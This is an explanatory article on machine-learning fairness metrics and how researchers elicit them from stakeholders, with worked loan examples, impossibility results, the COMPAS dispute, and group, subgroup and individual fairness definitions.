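# Eliciting Fairness Metrics from Stakeholders: Group and Individual Fairness in Machine Learning

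## What a fairness metric is and why people are asked to choose one

A fairness metric is a formula that scores how fair a model's decisions are. Banks, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial and which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. They and their critics can use a fairness metric to check those decisions. The idea is older than the debate about fairness in machine learning. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The number of proposed metrics has since grown to 109, with more than 20 in wide use, according to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025).

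These metrics often give conflicting results for the same model, so someone has to choose one, usually the team that builds the model. According to Luo and colleagues, these experts tend to choose metrics that are popular and easy to implement, or reuse one from an earlier evaluation, and nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness use a single metric. Researchers are increasingly turning instead to stakeholders, meaning anyone with a stake in the decision system. They use elicitation, which means learning a person's standard of fairness from their answers to structured questions.

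### A loan model in numbers

Most fairness metrics apply to binary classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two classes. A lender's classifier, for example, uses information such as an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether they would repay a loan. It usually does this by computing a score, in this case the estimated chance of repayment, and comparing it with a threshold. The lender approves applicants who score above the threshold and rejects those who score below it. Raising the threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more people who would repay.

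A sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, defines the groups being compared. Even if that attribute is deleted from the data, a model can still infer it from other features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that many features that each correlate slightly with group membership can together predict it quite accurately.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A 50 would repay it, and in group B 20 would, so the base rates of repayment are 50% and 20%. A model approves 40 repayers and 10 non-repayers in group A, and 16 repayers and 16 non-repayers in group B.

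| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Repayers among all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Approval rate | Approvals among all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate | Approvals among repayers | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | Refusals among repayers | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Approvals among non-repayers | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
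| True negative rate | Refusals among non-repayers | 40/50 = 80% | 64/80 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Repayers among the approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | Non-repayers among the refused | 40/50 = 80% | 64/68 = 94% |
| Accuracy | Correct predictions among all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

People who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group, and the model is right equally often in both. But one in five approved loans goes bad in group A, compared with one in two in group B. The gap arises because the groups have different base rates of repayment. The model wrongly approves 20% of non-repayers in each group, which produces 10 bad loans from group A's 50 non-repayers and 16 from group B's 80. Group B also has far fewer good loans, 16 compared with group A's 40.

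In this example, "positive" means a prediction of repayment, so a false positive is a loan to someone who does not pay it back. Other work on credit calls default the positive class, which swaps the names of the two errors. In criminal justice tools, the positive class is also the bad outcome, so a false positive is a person whom the model wrongly marks as a future offender, and that person bears the harm.

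The table also counts refused applicants who would have repaid, 10 in group A and 4 in group B. No lender could know these numbers, because lenders see repayment only among the people they approve, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss under the name "selective labels". A lender can calculate the approval rate and the positive predictive value from its own records, but the true and false positive rates require an assumption about everyone it turned away. Someone must also decide what counts as repaying. In the US Federal Reserve data that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyse, a borrower counts as a bad performer after, among other things, a payment 90 days late on any one account. A different cut-off would change the base rates and most of the table.

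### Comparing groups and comparing individuals

The rates above belong to group fairness, the family of definitions that require some statistic to be equal across groups. To check this, an evaluator computes the statistic for A and for B and compares the results. A lender can have a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and still approve one applicant while refusing another whose finances are almost identical. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, whichever group they come from. Somebody therefore has to decide which people are similar for the purpose of a loan, such as whether a steady job with low pay resembles an unsteady one with high pay. Luo and colleagues report that experts generally evaluate group fairness because nobody has a well-defined and general way to measure similarity.

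### Why data cannot make the choice

Suppose the lender sets a stricter threshold for group B only, and now approves 12 repayers and 3 non-repayers there. The positive predictive value in group B rises to 12/15, or 80%, which matches group A. The true positive rate falls to 12/20, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A. The lender has avoided 13 bad loans but refused 4 more people who would have repaid. More facts about repayment could not settle which version is fairer, because we are assuming that both sets of counts are complete and correct.

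When goals conflict like this, the models worth debating lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which any improvement on one goal makes another worse. The stricter version is more accurate (84.5% of all 200 predictions are correct, compared with 80% for the original), but the original gives repayers in the two groups more equal chances, so neither excludes the other from the frontier.

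In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had misclassified Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants rated higher risk, roughly the same share of each race was later rearrested. The two sides had computed different rates, and Mitchell and colleagues treat both findings as accurate.

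Most people would accept that like cases deserve like treatment, but this principle does not obviously help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows how it supports both parties. If people count as alike when they have the same true outcome, error rates should match across groups. If they count as alike when they have the same score, the score should predict equally well for each group. The entry also shows that the same errors can seem more or less unfair depending on how a tool is used. Wrongly flagging more Black than white prisoners as risky seems unfair when a flag means longer detention, and much less so when it means an offer of helpful services.

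Narayanan (2018) argues in *21 fairness definitions and their politics* that "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates", and that the search for one true definition of fairness is not worth pursuing. Mitchell and colleagues likewise hold that any definition encodes a social goal, and that more data will not reconcile people whose goals conflict. Data still matter a good deal, because better prediction would reduce both kinds of error, and a perfect predictor would leave no errors to trade off. But no lender has a perfect predictor, so the choice of metric determines who bears the errors.

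Some sceptics think the choice of metric is the wrong thing to argue about. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. A lender may approve and refuse loans fairly according to a metric, but that doesn't settle whether longer-term, lower-interest loans should have been available in the first place. When stakeholders answer a question about error rates, someone else has already framed the decision.

### Who has a stake, and in what

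The stakeholders in a decision system include the people it is used to make decisions about, the people who use it, those accountable for it, and the public. They have different interests in the choice of metric because the system's mistakes affect them differently.

An applicant who would repay a loan wants to know how likely such applicants are to be approved, which is the true positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that metrics like this one, which sort people by their actual outcome, are closest to the viewpoint of the people judged. Predictive values sort people by the decision they received, which reflects the decision-maker's viewpoint because a lender has only the prediction when deciding.

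If a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, the lender earns 30 units from group A under the original model (40 good loans less 10 bad) and breaks even on group B. But a default usually costs many times what a good loan earns. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use a ratio of six to one for illustration. At that ratio, the lender loses 20 units on group A and 80 on group B under the original model, and the stricter threshold for group B cuts the loss from that group to 6. The lender therefore has a strong reason to favour a metric that permits the stricter threshold, while people in group B who would repay have an equally strong reason to oppose it.

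People accountable for the system, such as a compliance department or a regulator, may care most about a legal benchmark. Experts often use one that requires the approval rate of one group to be at least 80% of the other's. In the example, the ratio is 32 to 50, or 64%, so the original model fails this test, which neither the lender nor the individual applicant had much reason to run.

In *Value Cards*, a toolkit for teaching computer science students, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe the same divergence in predicting reoffending. In their scenario, judges want accuracy, defendants want a low false positive rate, community members want a low false negative rate, and fairness advocates want small gaps between groups. They built eight models from the records of 3,000 defendants. One is right 70.4% of the time, near the top of the range, and wrongly flags only 10.1% of those who do not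 reoffend, but it misses 65.2% of those who do. It also wrongly flags 15.1% of African American defendants, compared with 5.7% of white defendants. A judge might accept this model for its accuracy, but a fairness advocate would reject it because of the gap between groups. These priorities are the designers' assumptions, however, and real defendants or judges might answer differently.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this general picture. It reports on workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit whose website recommends small loans for members of the public to fund. Kiva has to serve lenders, borrowers, the local partner organisations that help borrowers apply, and its own mission. Nine employees from five departments took part, and their roles often led them to prioritise the concerns of the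 group they worked with most closely. Borrowers did not attend, so any account of their interests came second-hand. The employees also raised issues that comparing outcomes does not capture, including whether the process was consistent and treated people with respect.

*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), an analysis of how different disciplines use the word, concludes that no single metric can satisfy everybody, because society places people in different situations to begin with and this makes the demands of different stakeholders conflict mathematically. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most existing definitions of fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and neglect those of disadvantaged groups. If Kasy is right, stakeholders who pick from the standard definitions are choosing mostly among metrics that reflect decision-makers'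 priorities.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask "who gets to define what is fair?" They doubt that researchers alone should define it, and argue for a central role for the people affected by the decisions and for experts who know the setting. Their argument is as much about who has a right to be heard as about who has relevant knowledge. It does not establish that stakeholders hold stable views on false positive rates, or that a researcher can learn those views by asking.

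### Four kinds of question

Few people can state their standard of fairness as a formula, so the methods differ mainly in what they ask for instead.

One approach is to show a respondent two models and ask which is better. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) use it in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* because people are often inaccurate when they state preferences in absolute terms. A respondent might see the rates of the original loan model beside those of the stricter version and choose between them. If the respondent understands the rates, each choice shows something about how they weigh accuracy against gaps between groups.

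People can answer questions about two individuals without using statistics. In Jung and colleagues' format, the respondent reads the details of two loan applicants and, without having to say who deserves a loan, chooses one of four answers: the model must treat them alike, it must treat the first at least as well as the second, it must treat the second at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint on how it treats them.

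Researchers can also explain the definitions and let people choose one or write their own, which is the most direct and most demanding method. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tried this with 18 members of the public in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. Each session took about 95 minutes, and participants had cards explaining eight metrics and a researcher to help turn their ideas into formulas. Such help makes the task possible but may also influence people's answers.

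The remaining option is to show people decisions that a model has already made and ask whether they are fair, or what the decision should have been. For example, a respondent might call it unfair that the lender refused an applicant in group B who would have repaid. The researcher then looks for the definition of fairness that best fits a set of these judgments. The respondent may never have had a definition in mind, and if two definitions agree on every case in the set, the researcher cannot use the judgments to choose between them.

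## Definitions that compare groups

Definitions of group fairness differ mainly in which people they compare. An evaluator might look at all applicants in each group, only those who would repay, or only those the lender approved. In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay), Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 for approval), S is the applicant's group, R is the model's score, and L is the set of factors the lender treats as legitimate grounds for a decision. For example, P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, S) is the share of a group's repayers that the model approves. Each definition requires the quantity in its formula to be the same in every group.

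| Definition | Quantity that must match | Group A | Group B | Does the original loan model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ S) | 50% | 32% | No |
| Conditional statistical parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ L, S) | Depends on L | Depends on L | Depends on L |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, S) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, S) and P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0, S) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
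| Predictive parity | P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, S) | 80% | 50% | No |
| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ R=r, S) for every score r | 80% if approved, 20% if refused | 50% if approved, 6% if refused | No, if approval and refusal are the only two scores |

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort the main definitions into three families. Independence means that the prediction is unrelated to the group, as in statistical parity. Separation means that it is unrelated to the group among people with the same true outcome, as in equalized odds. Sufficiency means that the true outcome is unrelated to the group among people with the same prediction, as in predictive parity. (Their printed formula for predictive parity swaps Y and Ŷ, which turns it into equal opportunity.)

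### Equal approval rates

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. It is also practical, because checking it doesn't require knowing outcomes, such as who would have repaid a loan. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that a test in the anti-discrimination framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is mathematically equivalent to statistical parity. The framework applies this test to organisations that use profiling to select people for closer investigation.

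*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two older objections to statistical parity. First, a lender could approve the best applicants in group A and unqualified ones in group B, and still satisfy parity if it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on group B. Second, statistical parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, a lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve those percentages and violate parity.

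Conditional statistical parity allows differences between groups that have an acceptable cause. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates if they have the same number of prior convictions. In the lending case, suppose that 75 applicants in group A and 30 in group B have steady jobs, and that the model approves 60% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of those without, whichever group they belong to. It then approves 45 + 5 = 50 applicants in group A and 18 + 14 = 32 in group B. The approvals that failed statistical parity meet this definition because the lender has classed job history as legitimate.

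The result therefore depends on who draws up the list of legitimate factors. If the list includes every variable, the condition imposes no constraint. A short list does not fully solve the problem either, since useful factors that are uncorrelated with race are hard to find.

### Equal chances for people with the same outcome

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives that a perfect predictor would satisfy. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. It places no limit on decisions about people who would not repay. A lender could approve 16 of group B's 20 repayers and all 80 of its non-repayers and still satisfy the definition, even though a loan may seriously harm someone who cannot repay it.

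Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. A lender that predicts well only for the majority cannot make full use of that accuracy, so it has a reason to collect better data on the minority.

However, unequal error rates are not always a sign of bad treatment. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecaster who predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days, a year in advance. The forecast gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain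 than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny.

Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the decision rule, a general problem that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls "infra-marginality". If one group has a larger share of high-risk people, applying the same threshold to accurate risk estimates will usually produce different error rates for each group. Equalizing those rates can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or some high-risk people as low-risk.

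### Predictions that mean the same in each group

Predictive parity requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in each group. It suits a decision-maker who wants an approval to mean the same thing in every group. However, a lender can satisfy it while approving very few applicants from one group. If the lender approved only four of the 20 people in group B who would repay, along with one who would not, the positive predictive value there would be 80%, the same as in group A, but the other 16 who would repay would not get a loan.

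Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Among people with a given score, the same proportion should repay in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which 70% of the people with a score of 70% must have the predicted outcome. They point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. For example, when a man and a woman have comparable criminal records, the woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason.

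A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a lender applies a threshold. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, and every approved applicant scores either 60% or 90%. If 30 of the 40 approved applicants in group A score 90%, but only 10 of the 40 in group B do, then 82.5% of group A's loans and 67.5% of group B's will be repaid.

Calibration can also hide deliberate discrimination. In a hypothetical case from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. White and Black defendants with a score of 20% reoffend equally often, so the scores are calibrated. The court then releases every white defendant, including the most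 dangerous, and detains the Black defendants who scored 40%. Similarly, a bank can practise redlining by scoring applicants only by neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated even though it refuses creditworthy members of a minority.

Most of these definitions are also what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they use only the true outcome, the prediction and the group. They don't account for what the features mean or how the model uses them, so two models can have identical rates even if most people would consider one much less fair.

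### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

The loan model passes equalized odds and fails predictive parity, and no adjustment could make it pass both unless it stopped approving non-repayers altogether. In a group of n people with base rate p, the number of true positives is TPR × p × n, where TPR is the true positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approvals that are true positives, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1−p) × n people who would not repay gives the false positive rate (FPR):

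FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B, it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The false positive rates match only because the predictive values differ. If the lender raised group B's predictive value to 80% and kept its true positive rate at 80%, group B's false positive rate would fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, while group A's would stay at 0.2. The model would have to approve 4 of group B's non-repayers instead of 16.

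Chouldechova published this formula and concluded that when base rates differ, a model with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first term is then the same for both groups. It also disappears with perfect prediction, because every approved applicant repays and both sides of the equation are zero. The formula requires only that there are no false positives, so the conflict also disappears for a lender that never approves a non-repayer, even if it refuses some repayers.

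Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration within each group, the same average score x for repayers across groups, and the same average score y for non-repayers across groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p and also equals p × x + (1−p) × y, so (1−p) × y = p × (1−x). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if y is 0 and x is 1, which is perfect prediction.

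The result holds however someone produces the scores, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk. Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can meet all three conditions even approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict because approval rates depend on base rates. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is its base rate, the share of applicants who repay. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the loan model, that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between approval rates of 50% and 32%. Bargh and colleagues conclude that both definitions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the latter case, repayers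 are no more likely to get a loan than non-repayers, so the model does no better than random selection.

This affects organisations that check only approval rates. In one of Bargh and colleagues' examples, a bank preselects 30% of the mortgage applicants in each of two groups, younger and more experienced workers, and 70% of those in each group who would repay. But it also preselects 26% of the younger workers who would not repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones. A check for statistical parity would miss that difference. It could also flag a model whose error rates are the same for both groups, as it would with the original loan model. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators check whether base rates differ before relying on statistical parity.

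### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became a public controversy in 2016, when ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The tool labels 5 to 7 as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high, and ProPublica counted both as higher risk. The reporters matched people to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They generally counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. Their analysis of errors covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. "Positive" here means a prediction of reoffending.

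| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its charge that COMPAS is biased on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe defended the tool with the predictive values, which are close for Black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was calibrated. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Some critics also thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants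 to be wrongly flagged, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off.

According to the formula, most of the gap follows from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (63%) and true positive rate (72%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. About 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups would have remained.

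The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants receive a longer penalty than everyone else. Under this policy, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If everyone ProPublica counted as higher risk served an extra year, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not.

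Closing the gap also has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a new model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. With a single risk threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates would be 32% and 14%. Equalising these two rates required a different threshold for each race, so people with similar risk could be treated differently. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7%, and that 14% of those detained would be people whom the single threshold would have released. For statistical parity, the estimates were 9% and 17%.

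All these figures rely on arrests as evidence of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. The recorded base rates may therefore exaggerate both the real difference between the groups and the conflict between the definitions. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake in the dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

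### Groups within groups

A model can pass a fairness test for each race and each sex and still fail badly for combinations of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a model that favours only Black men and white women. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for loans, and the lender approves only the Black men and the white women. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so statistical parity holds for race and for sex, even though the lender rejects every Black woman and every white man.

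Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for reducing unfairness often satisfy the test for single attributes but leave substantial violations for groups defined by combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that a survey might offer seven options for race, six for religion and 20 for country of origin. Those three questions define 840 groups, many with very few members. Demanding equal rates for every conceivable set of people would also make no sense, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong.

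In subgroup fairness, a compromise proposed by Kearns and colleagues, the evaluator chooses a large class of subgroups defined by simple rules on the sensitive attributes. For each subgroup, the evaluator multiplies the gap between its rate and the overall rate by its share of the population, and checks that the result is below a limit. In the example, Black women have a gap of 0.5 and make up a quarter of applicants, so the result is 0.125, well above a limit of 0.01. But a subgroup with the same gap that made up only 1% of applicants would pass, because its result would be 0.005. The evaluator weights by size because rates for tiny groups are unreliable, but this gives the smallest minorities the least protection.

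An auditor can search for the worst-treated subgroup without listing them all by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If the second model predicts who gets a loan better than a constant guess would, its rule points to a subgroup with an unusually high or low approval rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method is guaranteed to find such subgroups in every case, though ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. Their training procedure is a game between two algorithms, in which an "Auditor" looks for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation and a "Learner" adjusts the model in response. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 sensitive attributes, this procedure produced usefully accurate models with approximately equal false positive rates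 across a very large class of subgroups.

Multicalibration, proposed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, does the same for calibration. They were concerned about lenders that put little effort into learning about a disadvantaged group. Such a lender could give everyone in group B a score of 20%. The score would be calibrated, because 20 of the 100 would repay, but the lender would refuse all 20 of them. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every sufficiently large set of people that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four attributes. The rule need not mention a sensitive attribute. If enough people in group B have steady jobs and no missed payments, and 60% of them repay, the lender can no longer give them all a score of 20%.

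The algorithm searches for a set of people whose scores are too high or too low on average, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more such sets. A lender can use it for post-processing, which changes a trained model's outputs without retraining the model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the correction need not make the scores less accurate. The search has the same computational difficulty as auditing for subgroup fairness. Multicalibration also leaves error rates unequal when base rates differ, and because it assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, it cannot fix a score learned from biased arrest records.

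## Definitions that compare individuals

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned the principle of treating similar people similarly into a rule about pairs of people. The rule uses a similarity metric, a distance that measures how different two people are for the decision at hand. The difference between their scores may be no larger than this distance.

### Limiting the gap between two scores

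If f(x) is the model's score for person x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between x and x′, every pair of people must satisfy:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. Later work, such as *FairExpand* (2025), often multiplies the distance by a constant, and a larger constant allows larger gaps.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe apply for a loan. Ana and Ben have similar incomes, debts and job histories, while Chloe has much more debt.

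| Pair | Distance | Scores | Gap | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.32 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |

The lender could bring all three pairs within the limit by either raising Ben's score to 0.75 or lowering Ana's to 0.75. With a constant of 2, the original scores would pass.

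Dwork and colleagues treat a score as a person's chance of a favourable decision, so the lender would in effect draw lots, giving Ana an 80% chance of a loan. A fixed cut-off breaks the fairness condition. If Ana scores 0.80, Ben scores 0.75 and the cut-off is 0.78, Ana is certain to get a loan and Ben is certain not to, so their chances differ by 1 although they are only 0.05 apart. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people's features vary continuously, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy the condition only by giving everyone the same answer.

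Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. The lender then picks the scores that best serve its own interests from those that satisfy the rule. The metric does not determine who should score highly, so scores of 0.20 for Ana, 0.25 for Ben and 0.50 for Chloe would also satisfy the rule, although they favour the applicant with the most debt.

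Ana and Ben are enough to prove that the original model breaks the rule, whoever else applies. By contrast, adding or removing one applicant can change whether a model satisfies statistical parity. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a definition is individual if evidence from so few people can prove a violation. They also criticise the Lipschitz condition for not identifying who was treated unfairly. Ben may feel that his score is too low, but the violation could equally mean that Ana's is too high.

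### Thresholds and nearest neighbours

A simpler version sets a maximum distance at which two people count as similar and a tolerance, which is the largest score gap allowed between them. If the maximum distance is 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.05, Ana and Ben count as similar and their score gap of 0.10 is too large. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this version as equivalent to the Lipschitz condition, but scores can satisfy one and violate the other. The threshold version places no limit on Chloe's score, because Chloe does not count as similar to Ana or Ben. It also allows a score gap within the tolerance between two people at distance zero, while the Lipschitz condition requires the lender to give them identical scores.

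Experiments often use a consistency score, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Fair Representations*. For each person, the evaluator finds the k most similar people in the data and compares the person's prediction with the average prediction for those neighbours:

consistency = 1 − average over all people of |prediction − neighbours' average prediction|

Suppose the lender approves four of Ben's five nearest neighbours, so their average is 0.8. Refusing Ben adds a gap of 0.8 to the calculation, and approving him adds 0.2. A score close to 1 means the model treats most people much like their neighbours.

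The score is easy to compute because the evaluator can measure distance directly on the features in the dataset, but relying on those features is also its main weakness. If the data include postcodes, two applicants with the same finances may count as distant because they live in different neighbourhoods, so a bank that practises redlining could still get a high score. Ben-David and colleagues complain that practitioners often adopt whatever metric is available without arguing that it captures what matters for the decision.

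### Never preferring the less qualified

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) compares people on merit, so it needs no outside metric. In lending, merit means the expected return on the loan. A lender may give one applicant a better chance of a loan than another only if the first has a higher expected return. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), calls this meritocratic fairness. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, it identifies who is wronged, namely the better applicant with the worse chance, and it doesn't limit how far two applicants' chances of a loan can differ. A lender may therefore always choose someone with a 71% chance of repaying over someone with a 70% chance.

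A lender that knew everyone's merit would have no reason to break this rule, but lenders have to learn who repays by making loans. Joseph and colleagues study a lender that repeatedly chooses among applicants from several groups and sees the result only for the applicant it picks. Until the evidence shows that one applicant is better, the lender must give both the same chance, which slows learning. In the simplest case, where merit depends only on the group, an unrestricted learner needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of groups before it performs reasonably well, while a fair learner needs a number proportional to the cube of that number. With ten groups, and ignoring constants, the fair learner needs 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

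The rule also depends on what counts as merit. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that the approach assumes quality can be observed and measured without error. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) adds that oppression affects who has merit, so a lender that rewards merit may reproduce the bias it was trying to avoid.

### The same person with a different attribute

Another approach compares an applicant with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. With S for the group and X for the person's other features, the definition is:

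P(Ŷ<sub>S←s</sub> = y ∣ X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ<sub>S←s′</sub> = y ∣ X=x, S=s)

The subscript S←s′ means setting the group to s′ and updating everything that the group affects. Computing these updates requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises.

Suppose discrimination lowers every woman's income by 10,000, so that women earn 35,000 on average and men earn 45,000. One woman earns 40,000. The evaluator infers the background factors, such as skill, that put her 5,000 above the average for women, then changes her sex in the model and recalculates her income, which becomes 50,000. A lender that approves everyone earning over 45,000 would refuse her but approve her if she were a man, so its rule fails counterfactual fairness.

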